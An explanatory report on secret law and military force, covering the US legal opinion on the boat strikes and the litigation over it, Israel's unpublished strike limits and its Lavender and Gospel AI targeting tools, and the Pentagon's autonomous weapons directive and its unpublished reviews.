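| Trump's strike rules | October 2017 | April 2021 | 3.5 years |
| Biden's strike rules | October 2022 | Mid-2023 | About 0.7 years |
| Hegseth's directive | Early 2025 | Not at the time | Unknown |
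| OLC opinion on boat strikes | September 2025 | Not by mid-November 2026 | At least 1.2 years |

Of the three sets of presidential rules, only Biden's was public for most of the time it applied. There is no obvious sign that its early release helped anyone escape a strike, though outsiders would be unlikely to hear of such a case.

### How Congress makes a secret rule

Classified annexes to congressional committee reports do not normally bind an agency. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that a committee's spending instructions have no legal force unless Congress puts them into the statute.

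Drafters give an annex the force of law by referring to it in a public sentence of the bill. That sentence can require an agency to spend money as the annex directs. It can also go further, as in the defense authorization act for 1991, which declared that its annex was "hereby incorporated into this Act". Both chambers passed that sentence and the president signed it, so the annex became law although its text does not appear in the published statute.

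Rudesill counted nearly two statutes a year with such provisions. Goitein noted that the practice rose sharply in the Congresses before 2016 and found evidence that some provisions went beyond budgets and staffing to regulate what agencies do. These counts measure how often Congress uses the method, but not how much law it makes this way, because one sentence can enact a single line or hundreds of pages.

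In January 2014 The Washington Post reported that the annex to a $1.1 trillion spending bill restricted spending on transferring armed drones, or the authority to carry out strikes, from the CIA to the Pentagon. Obama had wanted the military to take over more of the program. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the intelligence committee, had argued that the CIA was more patient than the military and more careful about civilians.

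Both sides had respectable arguments, but most of the country could not follow them. The Pentagon can publicly acknowledge a strike, but the CIA acts covertly and usually cannot. Congress used a secret provision to keep the strikes with the CIA. The House passed the bill on the day the Post published its story, and the Senate followed a day later. Without the annex, outsiders cannot check the exact wording of the restriction or how long it lasted.

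### What is known about the boat strike opinion

On September 2, 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they said was smuggling drugs. Trump announced that they had killed 11 "terrorists". More strikes followed there and in the eastern Pacific. By late October 2026, the research group InSight Crime had counted at least 238 deaths in 79 operations (Ramirez, 2026, *U.S. Judge Demands Identification of Those with Access to Military Strike Justification*). The government has not published evidence that all of the dead were traffickers.

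OLC's opinion is dated September 5, three days after the first attack. Watzel states that OLC had given the advice several weeks earlier, at a meeting with senior lawyers from the White House, the National Security Council and three other agencies. He says the opinion records and explains that advice. The government therefore had legal advice before it killed anyone, but apparently did not yet have the finished opinion.

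Lawmakers and unnamed officials have described the document's main points. Representative Himes said it had 48 or 49 pages. It reportedly treats the campaign as a "non-international armed conflict", the legal term for a war between a state and an organized armed group. In such a war, soldiers may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. Himes explained that this kind of conflict requires violence too serious for the police to handle and a group organized somewhat like an army. In its brief, the ACLU (2026) denies that drug trafficking meets either condition.

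CNN reported that the opinion covers a secret list of cartels, including some that the administration had not publicly named as terrorist organizations. According to The Washington Post, the opinion also concludes that troops who take part in the strikes would not be exposed to prosecution.

Trump has said that the drugs on each destroyed boat would have killed 25,000 Americans. According to officials who spoke to The Intercept (2025), the legal opinion instead treats the drugs as a military target on the grounds that the money from selling them pays for the cartels' war. Voters' arguments over Trump's figure may therefore have little to do with the legal case.

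A later opinion supports part of this account. In December 2025 OLC approved the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in a memo that is now public. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* points to a passage about the boat strikes, in which OLC treats civilians who assist in "war-sustaining activities" as taking a direct part in hostilities. This classification matters because civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part. The United States has long claimed the right to bomb things that finance an enemy, such as oil tankers belonging to Islamic State, but treating the people who carry the goods as fighters goes much further.

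### Who in Congress could read it

Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked for the opinion at a hearing on October 7, 2025. Charles Young, a former Pentagon lawyer whom Trump had nominated as the Army's general counsel, replied that he had no authority to share it. He added that the Obama administration had also gone years without sharing its legal basis for strikes. Shaheen said she had not supported that.

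The administration showed the opinion to a group of Republican senators on October 29, and then to selected Democrats. By mid-November it had allowed members of Congress and some staff to read the opinion. The White House press secretary said on December 1 that all 535 members and the relevant committees' lawyers could read it.

Yet at a hearing in July 2026, Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on defense spending, complained that the Justice Department had refused to release the opinion to him even in a classified setting. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, answered that the head of OLC had come to explain the legal basis several times, according to a letter to the court from the ACLU (2026). Blanche did not say Coons could have read the opinion. The two accounts may be compatible if the administration let members read the opinion for a time but not keep a copy.

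Those who did read the opinion disagreed about its quality. Senator Eric Schmitt, a Republican, said the strikes were "completely authorized". Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, told the Senate that the opinion contained critical errors, including a view of presidential war powers based on a misquotation of founding-era documents. A misquotation is easy to prove by showing the text, but Kaine could only assert it because the opinion is secret.

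Thirteen members of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the administration to publish the opinion on November 24. A few days later, The Washington Post reported that on September 2 the military had killed two survivors of the first attack as they clung to the wreckage. The White House maintained that the strike followed the law of armed conflict. Reporters revealed the killings, rather than the lawmakers who had seen the legal opinion, and even a complete copy of the opinion would not have disclosed them.

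### Whether drone strikes are "hostilities"

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities" and to stop after 60 days unless Congress approves. Trump reported the first boat strike on September 4, 2025, so the 60 days ended in early November, and Congress had not authorized the campaign.

T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, reportedly told lawmakers that the limit did not apply because the strikes were not hostilities. He argued that Americans were in no danger, since the military was mostly using drones launched from ships too far away for anyone on the boats to shoot back. It is unclear whether OLC's September opinion includes this argument. A headline in Techdirt's *Trump OLC On Boat Strikes* (2025) mocked the reasoning for making it easier to justify killing people when they pose less of a threat. However,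 Gaiser's argument concerned whether the president needs Congress's permission, not whether the killings are lawful.

Gaiser had a precedent in the 2011 bombing of Libya, when the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, argued that the operation fell short of hostilities because American forces faced little risk, had suffered no casualties and were playing a limited part. OLC's acting head and the Pentagon's chief lawyer disagreed, but Obama sided with Koh, showing that a president can override OLC when its answer is inconvenient.

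The purpose of the resolution gives Gaiser's reading some support. Congress passed it during the Vietnam War, when American casualties were a large part of the public's anger. But the House committee that drafted it said it chose "hostilities" because the word was somewhat broader than "armed conflict". The administration's justification for killing the crews depends on there being an armed conflict, and it is hard to see how a conflict serious enough to suspend the ordinary rules against killing could be too minor to count as hostilities. If Gaiser's argument holds, a president can fight indefinitely without Congress wherever the enemy cannot reach American forces, and remote weapons make it easier to keep those forces out of reach.

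### Confidential advice and the risk of drift

Watzel defends confidentiality partly with the common argument that officials who expect legal advice to be published will ask for it orally or not at all. He also argues that agencies must be able to trust OLC with sensitive facts, and that officials would stop explaining their legal position in public if doing so could force the release of the underlying memo.

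The last point is plausible, because public speeches helped the ACLU and The New York Times obtain the al-Awlaki opinion. The warning about oral advice is harder to accept in a case like this. Commanders and pilots want written protection if a later administration might call their actions murder. Himes said that an OLC opinion promising immunity from prosecution "feels sufficient to tick the box" for military officers. People who need that assurance will probably keep asking for it in writing, even if the public can eventually read it.

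Critics argue that legal opinions which nobody outside government can test tend to go a little further each time. The strikes on al-Awlaki and on the boats offer some evidence. In 2010 Barron could cite an authorization from Congress, a named target, intelligence about his part in attacks, and a finding that capture was infeasible. Congress had not authorized the 2025 boat strikes, and the Pentagon reportedly could not confirm who was on the first boat, which had turned around before the attack. Coast guards routinely arrest smugglers at sea. Even John Yoo, the former OLC lawyer who wrote much of the torture memos, argued in The Washington Post that a military campaign against the drug trade would be unconstitutional.

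Secrecy cannot fully explain OLC's extreme opinions, because the office publishes some of them. In April 2026 it declared the Presidential Records Act, which requires presidents to preserve their official papers, unconstitutional. Historians sued, and on May 20 Judge Bates found the act likely constitutional and ordered most White House staff to comply, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026). In August OLC published an opinion on the president's conversations with private advisers, and the legal newsletter Executive Functions soon accused it of exaggerating the state of the law. Publication did not make either opinion more careful, but it let opponents answer the actual argument, and in the first case a judge blocked the policy within weeks.

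Opponents of the boat strikes have had to proceed without the unpublished legal text. Relatives of two men from Trinidad and Tobago have sued over their deaths, and NOTUS's *Trump's 'License to Kill' Boat Strike Policy Faces a Reckoning* reported that the government's arguments were due in June 2026. That case could test whether the killings were lawful, which a FOIA suit cannot do. In *New FOIA Lawsuit*, New York Times reporter Savage announced that the newspaper is also suing for the full surveillance videos of three strikes, including the first.

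### The lawsuit over the memo

The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights requested the boat strike opinion in October 2025 and sued in December. In March 2026, the government released a redacted email chain but withheld the entire opinion. Jay Clayton, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, and Aronoff argued that the opinion's analysis depended on classified facts about military plans, foreign governments, intelligence sources and covert action. Clayton has since become Director of National Intelligence, and senators are pressing him to release the surveillance court's opinion on search filters.

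The two sides narrowed their dispute over the classified passages, and *Judge rejects Trump admin excuses for withholding OLC memo* (Kalmbacher, 2026) reports that their concessions could in theory allow a limited release with redactions. The main dispute is over privilege, and the government claimed separate privileges for internal deliberations, lawyers' advice to clients, and communications with the president and his close advisers. Common Dreams reported that Judge Paul Engelmayer asked at a June hearing, "Wouldn't that be true of any OLC memo?"

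On September 30 Engelmayer rejected the first two claims. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026) quotes his finding that the Pentagon had treated the memo as its "effective law and policy governing the boat strikes". General Dan Caine, the country's most senior military officer, had testified that commanders rigorously followed the memo's guidance. The ruling is a rare success for the working law doctrine, and it depended on the fact that officials had cited the memo to defend the campaign.

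The presidential privilege is harder to overcome. The government argues that it covers a whole document, including a final decision, and survives even if an agency adopts the document as working law. The ACLU (2026) disputes this. If the government is right, the White House could shield almost any opinion on the use of force by being the one to request it.

Engelmayer wanted to know who had read the memo, because the government may lose the privilege if the memo circulated well beyond the president's advisers. He wrote that a commander's need to know the limits of his authority "does not make him a presidential adviser", according to ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026). He also noted that commanders could have followed the memo without seeing it, if someone had told them its conclusions. He ordered the government to give him the memo to read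 in private.

The government asked the judge to reconsider. On October 27 he ordered it to tell him confidentially who had read the memo, when and why. Ramirez reports that the judge gave it 14 days. Watzel filed a second declaration on November 10. The judge issued an order about it a week later, and the government replied on November 18. That reply is the most recent filing listed in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, which shows no release of the opinion.

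## Israel's unpublished strike limits and its AI target lists

In its war in Gaza, Israel used unpublished strike rules alongside AI tools for finding targets. At 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, hours after Hamas attacked southern Israel, the military's leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, made the order public more than 14 months later. By then much of the public argument was about the software, which helped officers decide whom or what to bomb but did not set how many civilians they could risk killing.

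### What the tools produced

Two tools, Lavender and the Gospel, became widely known. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Gospel marks buildings the army believes militants use, while Lavender marks people. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military has said the Gospel finds targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

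The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers trained it on data about known militants, and it looked for other people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, describes a system like this and gives examples of suspicious characteristics, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

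A person chooses the cut-off score above which Lavender marks someone as a target. Its list reached 37,000 names at its peak, but a senior officer told +972 that the total changed with the definition of a Hamas operative. When officers ran short of targets, they lowered the cut-off. Under the broader definitions, the software began to list police officers and civil defense workers.

About two weeks into the war, according to the same sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred names from the AI-generated list by hand and found that about 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence for each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

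The 10 percent error rate came from one sample, and a lower cut-off would probably have produced more errors, so multiplying the rate by 37,000 does not give a reliable count of people wrongly listed. It is also unclear whether the rate includes the error that the senior officer called most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son or brother.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. It told The Guardian in a statement that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify every target.

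Kingsley's reporting supports part of this. Sixteen soldiers and officials described Lavender to the newspaper as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. But +972 obtained a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI center described a system that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. He stressed that humans set the threshold and made the decisions. His description is hard to reconcile with the claim that no system tries to predict who is a terrorist.

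Verification seems to have varied by unit. Some officers told The New York Times that they confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three others said that in some units, a man's presence in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot settle such questions without full access to the military's systems.

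### The order and its later changes

Israeli procedures set four levels of civilian risk for a strike, allowing zero, up to 5, up to 10 or up to 20 civilian deaths. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians. They could sometimes risk 5 deaths, and only rarely 10 or more. The October 7 order made the highest level standard, let officers attack the lowest-ranking fighters, and made warning shots optional. Officers needed a senior commander's approval only if the target was close to a sensitive site such as a school.

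On October 8, a second order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials called it a precautionary cap. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told The New York Times that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota. The military removed the cap two days after the order. Senior generals, and sometimes politicians, approved strikes that each endangered more than 100 people to target a few Hamas leaders.

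From November 5, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when they attacked low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered more than 10 civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered 10 or fewer.

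The sources who spoke to +972 described a policy that changed more. One said the early limit was 20, another said 15, and the senior officer said it fell from 15 to 5 after the first week and then rose again. The New York Times reviewed military records and confirmed the orders with officers who knew their content, so its dates are probably more reliable.

The military acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement, the instructions on when soldiers may use force. It said its forces had consistently followed the law in an unprecedented conflict against fighters who hid among civilians and in tunnels. A senior officer added that on October 7 Israel's leaders thought the country's existence was at stake and feared a second invasion from Lebanon.

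In its earlier statement to The Guardian, the IDF said that its legal policy on who counts as a lawful target did not change during the war. Both statements can be true, because the army could keep the same public legal principle while multiplying the number of bystanders an officer could put at risk.

### How the limit changes the permitted harm

An example with invented numbers, which is not an estimate of deaths in Gaza, shows why the limit matters so much. Suppose a list contains 1,000 names, 10 percent of them wrong, and the army strikes each person once. Only the permitted number of civilian deaths per strike changes.

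| Permitted civilian deaths per strike | People attacked by mistake | Permitted deaths of bystanders | Of these, in strikes on the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 100 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

If engineers halved the error rate, the army would attack 50 fewer people by mistake, but the highest limit would still permit 20,000 bystander deaths. Halving that limit would reduce the permitted deaths to 10,000. Many strikes would kill fewer bystanders than the limit allows.

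The limit also affects which software is useful. According to +972, a program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a man on the target list entered his family's home. An officer who received that alert would usually have to hold fire under a limit of zero, but could strike under a limit of 20.

But an officer applies the limit to an estimate of how many people are nearby, and the estimate may be wrong. Kingsley reports that the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with prewar levels. Officers then usually assumed a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighborhood. On November 16, 2023, a strike aimed at a tunnel hit a house in a largely deserted part of Gaza City. The formula would have given an estimate of only a handful of people, but survivors said 52 were inside and at least 42 died.

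That month, American special operations officers began warning the Israelis about the formula. The military rarely counted the civilian dead afterwards, so it had little means of checking the estimates. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### What the law requires

International law sets no maximum number of civilian deaths. The principle of distinction requires armies to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the words of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Israel has not joined the protocol but accepts the principle. Commanders must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians.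 Lawyers judge the decision to attack by what the commander knew or should have known beforehand, so heavy civilian casualties alone do not prove a violation.

A limit of 20 is therefore not unlawful in itself. Killing a commander who is about to launch a major attack might justify that risk, but it is much harder to see how killing a single low-ranking guard could. The legality of the Israeli policy depends largely on whether officers weighed each strike or assumed that any strike within the limit was allowed.

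The IDF says its procedures require an individual assessment for each strike. One officer told +972 that the army needed no special permission to bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, even if the strike would kill 20 civilians. "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist", he said. If he is right, the army had replaced the judgment that the law requires with a fixed number. By comparison, an American general quoted by +972 said the limit on civilian deaths for a strike on a low-level Islamic State commander was typically zero.

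No rule of international law obliges an army to publish its rules of engagement. States must train their forces in the law of war, give commanders legal advisers and investigate suspected war crimes, and many also review new weapons for legality. They can do all this while keeping strike limits secret. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most of the surveillance cases. If Hamas knew that officers could risk 20 civilian deaths in a strike, it could try to keep 21 civilians around each fighter. This justification is weaker once the army has changed the limit, and it does not apply to hiding how senior an officer must be to approve a strike.

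### Who could object to the order

Military lawyers were best placed to object, since they often sit in the group that reviews a planned strike. Intelligence officers told The Guardian that before the war, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed off on it, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After October 7, they said, pressure grew to find targets faster. An officer told +972 that the army's international law department had never before given "sweeping approval" to such a high limit. If that is accurate, the lawyers had accepted the limit itself, so checking strikes against it would not have shown them a problem.

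Israel's Supreme Court has been more willing than American courts to hear cases about military force. According to the International Commission of Jurists' summary, the court ruled in 2006 that suspected terrorists remain civilians whom the army may target only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The judges added that someone who joins an armed group and carries out a chain of attacks does not regain protection between attacks. They also required an independent investigation after each targeted killing. The IDF holds that membership of an armed wing is enough to make a person a target, which seems broader than the court's rule, at least for members who do little fighting.

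The court has also considered rules of engagement directly. In May 2018 it dismissed a petition by human rights groups against the rules for using force at protests along the Gaza fence (Chachko and Shany, 2018, *The Supreme Court of Israel Dismisses a Petition Against Gaza Rules*). In March 2025 it rejected a challenge to Israel's policy on humanitarian aid during the war (Just Security, *Limited Protection*). The court does review wartime policy, but human rights groups could not challenge the 20-death limit in the autumn of 2023, when the bombing was heaviest, because they did not know about it.

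The Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee oversees the army, mostly in closed meetings. Kingsley's detailed account of the order mentions no parliamentary approval or review, and the public cannot tell whether any members saw the order.

### What the inquiries examined

The Israeli military's main body for reviewing possible war crimes in Gaza is its Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism, created in 2014. It makes a preliminary assessment and advises the military's chief lawyer on whether to open a criminal investigation. *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended* (2026), an article by a staff member of the human rights group Yesh Din, counts 664 incidents referred to the mechanism before October 2023, of which 41 led to criminal investigations. The article adds that Israel cites its own investigations when arguing that the International Criminal Court should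 not intervene.

The mechanism has reviewed about 150 incidents from the current war, according to i24NEWS's *IDF investigates 5 incidents in which civilians were killed during Gaza war* (2026). On August 19, 2026, the military announced decisions on five of them. It opened criminal investigations into the deaths of five-year-old Hind Rajab, her relatives and two paramedics, and into the killing of 15 people, including medical workers, in Tel al-Sultan. It declined to open a criminal investigation into the deaths of seven World Central Kitchen aid workers, although it had already removed two officers and reprimanded four senior commanders over that strike. The other two cases, both involving Médecins Sans Frontières, also ended without a criminal investigation.

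None of the five was an airstrike on a suspected militant at home, the type of attack that the October 7 order made much easier. A body that looks for "exceptional" incidents may also miss the effects of a permissive rule, because knowingly risking 20 lives was not exceptional under that rule.

Soldiers and intelligence officers who spoke to journalists supplied most of what is publicly known about the limits. The army began the first tightening in November 2023, before either investigation appeared, so the press did not cause it. Kingsley reports that the change came amid a global outcry and efforts to save ammunition, and +972's sources also mention American pressure.

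### Microsoft's withdrawal

A press report had a more direct effect on Microsoft, one of the military's suppliers. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The story concerned mass surveillance, not the strike limits. Microsoft's public terms of service prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

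On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he said that the company had found evidence supporting elements of The Guardian's story, including records of the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands. Microsoft had not looked at the stored material because it promises customers privacy. Smith credited The Guardian's sources with information that Microsoft could not access.

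The withdrawal probably did little to stop the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the story, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech* reports that an Israeli official told CNN the decision had not impaired the military's operations.

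Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, did not change the findings and confirmed that the outside law firm had not examined the customer's content either. Microsoft promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts, a review of how it manages employees with foreign security clearances, and a new way for staff to raise concerns. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, reported that the inquiry had examined conflicting loyalties among employees in Tel Aviv, some of whom had served in Unit 8200. The summary did not mention the departure of the head of Microsoft's Israeli business, which Microsoft had announced in May.

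## The Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive and its unpublished reviews

The Pentagon publishes its main rule on weapons that select their own targets, Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". But it does not routinely publish the decisions its officials make under the directive, so outsiders cannot tell which weapons they have reviewed, approved or exempted. In Israel, by contrast, the public learned about the targeting software long before it learned the rule limiting civilian deaths.

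Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon reissued it on January 25, 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, an annotated copy of the directive, Scharre (2023) calls this the first major update. Scharre is a former official who led the group that drafted the original.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

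The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A missile that an operator sends at a column she has spotted is therefore semi-autonomous, whereas one sent to look for any tank of that model is autonomous.

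Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must ensure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version does not use that phrase either. Yet in June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Anyone can see that this statement is wrong because the directive is public.

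The vague wording can reasonably be defended because a single fixed requirement would not suit every situation. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a volley of missiles, too little time to approve every shot, while a planner choosing a building to bomb may have days. But the vagueness leaves the reviewing officials to decide what the phrase requires for each weapon. An approval of one drone is secret implementation. If the reviewers have settled on a general answer, such as that an operator need not see the target before a certain kind of drone attacks it, that answer comes close to secret law.

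### The senior reviews

Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

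In the first review, these officials examine the design and the plans. They must verify that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator for instructions if it cannot. They also check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. By the second review they need evidence, including tests under realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon. Operators must have adequate training and controls they can understand. Engineers must also have shown that they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

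A weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what the officials approved. This is a sensible way to handle software that changes after approval, but it works only if somebody recognizes a change as substantial.

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously
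- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects as targets
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by attacking only objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber tools. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need for this directive to cover them.

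The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior reviews in "cases of urgent military need". A waiver does not cancel the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

It is unclear whether any weapon has ever gone through the senior review. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for those that did. The first would suggest caution or skilful use of the exemptions, and the second would suggest that the main safeguard had never operated. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that a Pentagon official declined to settle the question at a briefing in January 2023 because he could not comment "on individual weapons systems".

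### One drone's path through the rules

Suppose the Army wants a small attack drone. An operator chooses a type of armored vehicle, marks a five-kilometer square on a map and launches the drone, which circles for up to an hour and dives at the first vehicle of that type it recognizes. The drone is autonomous because the operator has chosen a type of vehicle and not a particular group of vehicles. None of the exemptions applies because the drone attacks and does not merely defend.

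| Step | Record it creates | What an outsider can read |
|---|---|---|
| The Army decides whether the drone needs senior review | A written reason, if it decides the drone is exempt | The list of exemptions |
| Lawyers make a preliminary review | A legal memo | The duty to make one |
| Three officials approve development | An approval | The list of things they must check |
| Testers try the drone in realistic conditions | Test plans and results | The general standard, and at most a summary of results |
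| Lawyers complete their review and three officials approve fielding | A legal memo and a second approval | The list of things they must check |
| Engineers change the recognition software | More test results, and perhaps new approvals | The rule about substantial changes |
| Alternatively, the deputy secretary waives the senior reviews | A waiver | The words "urgent military need" |

The Pentagon can announce any of these decisions, and a budget document or a manufacturer's advertisement may reveal that the drone exists. But the directive does not require the department to publish the records in the middle column.

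If the drone instead sends a picture back and waits for the operator to choose a vehicle, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, though its airframe, camera and recognition software may be identical to those of an autonomous drone. The classification depends on how the military intends to use it. Commanders may not later switch the drone to autonomous use without approval, but someone who found the wreckage could not tell which mode the operator had used.

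A service that is unsure whether its weapon needs senior approval can ask a Pentagon working group. The group advises only on request, so a service confident of its own answer need not ask. Human Rights Watch wanted the department to make clear who decides whether a review is necessary. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The initial decision about how to classify a weapon may matter more than any later approval, since an official who calls a drone semi-autonomous removes most of the later steps.

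### Legal reviews of new weapons

The directive's legal reviews are part of an international practice. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires a legal review of each weapon. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the review must cover modifications as well as all applicable domestic and international law. The Pentagon's general counsel takes part if the weapon goes to senior review.

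In these reviews, lawyers assess the weapon and its expected uses. They might ask whether soldiers can aim it at a military target, or whether a treaty bans it. They do not decide in advance whether a commander's attack on a particular street will be lawful.

Article 36 does not oblige governments to publish their findings, and few do. Governments have good reasons to withhold some of what they find. A review of the imaginary drone might show that its software confuses armored vehicles with farm machinery in fog, which an enemy could exploit. Manufacturers also want to protect their designs, and lawyers may be less candid if they expect their advice to be published.

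Human Rights Watch argues that the directive's reviews must be transparent to build trust, monitor the policy and hold officials to it. Publishing the reviews would also let other lawyers check their reasoning. The directive makes each military service responsible for the legal review of weapons it wants to buy, so the first lawyers to examine a weapon usually work for an organization with an interest in approving it.

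The case for disclosure is stronger for AI than for most older weapons. A lawyer who reviews a new bullet can expect it to behave the same way next year. Recognition software that can distinguish tanks from buses in a desert may do worse in a city, and an update may change its errors. The legal conclusion therefore depends on which tests the lawyer saw and which places those tests covered. A government could disclose how it treats software updates, what kinds of evidence its lawyers require and whether that evidence came from independent testers, while keeping the error rates secret.

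### What Congress learns

Congress requires the Pentagon to give it some of the information that the public lacks. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires regular reports to the same committees through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

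Congressional legislation to add a section 130g to title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, gives the secretary 30 days after a waiver to notify the same committees. The notice must identify the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last.

None of these provisions gives the public a right to the reports or notices, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published any. A notice can arrive after the weapon is in use and need not include the test results or the legal review. The committees cannot veto the waiver. If officials wrongly classify a weapon as semi-autonomous, they will treat the review as inapplicable and seek no waiver, so the committees will receive no waiver notice.

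In the summer of 2026, a Senate panel approved new rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS reported that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would put some of the directive's testing requirements for fully autonomous weapons into law. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

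Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the defense bill meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Lawmakers were still negotiating the final bill in mid-November. Putting the tests into a statute would matter because a defense secretary, who can rewrite a directive, cannot repeal a law.

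### The update due in September 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to a law firm's summary of the order, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The deadline was September 3. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, and therefore whether the definitions, exemptions or reviews have changed.

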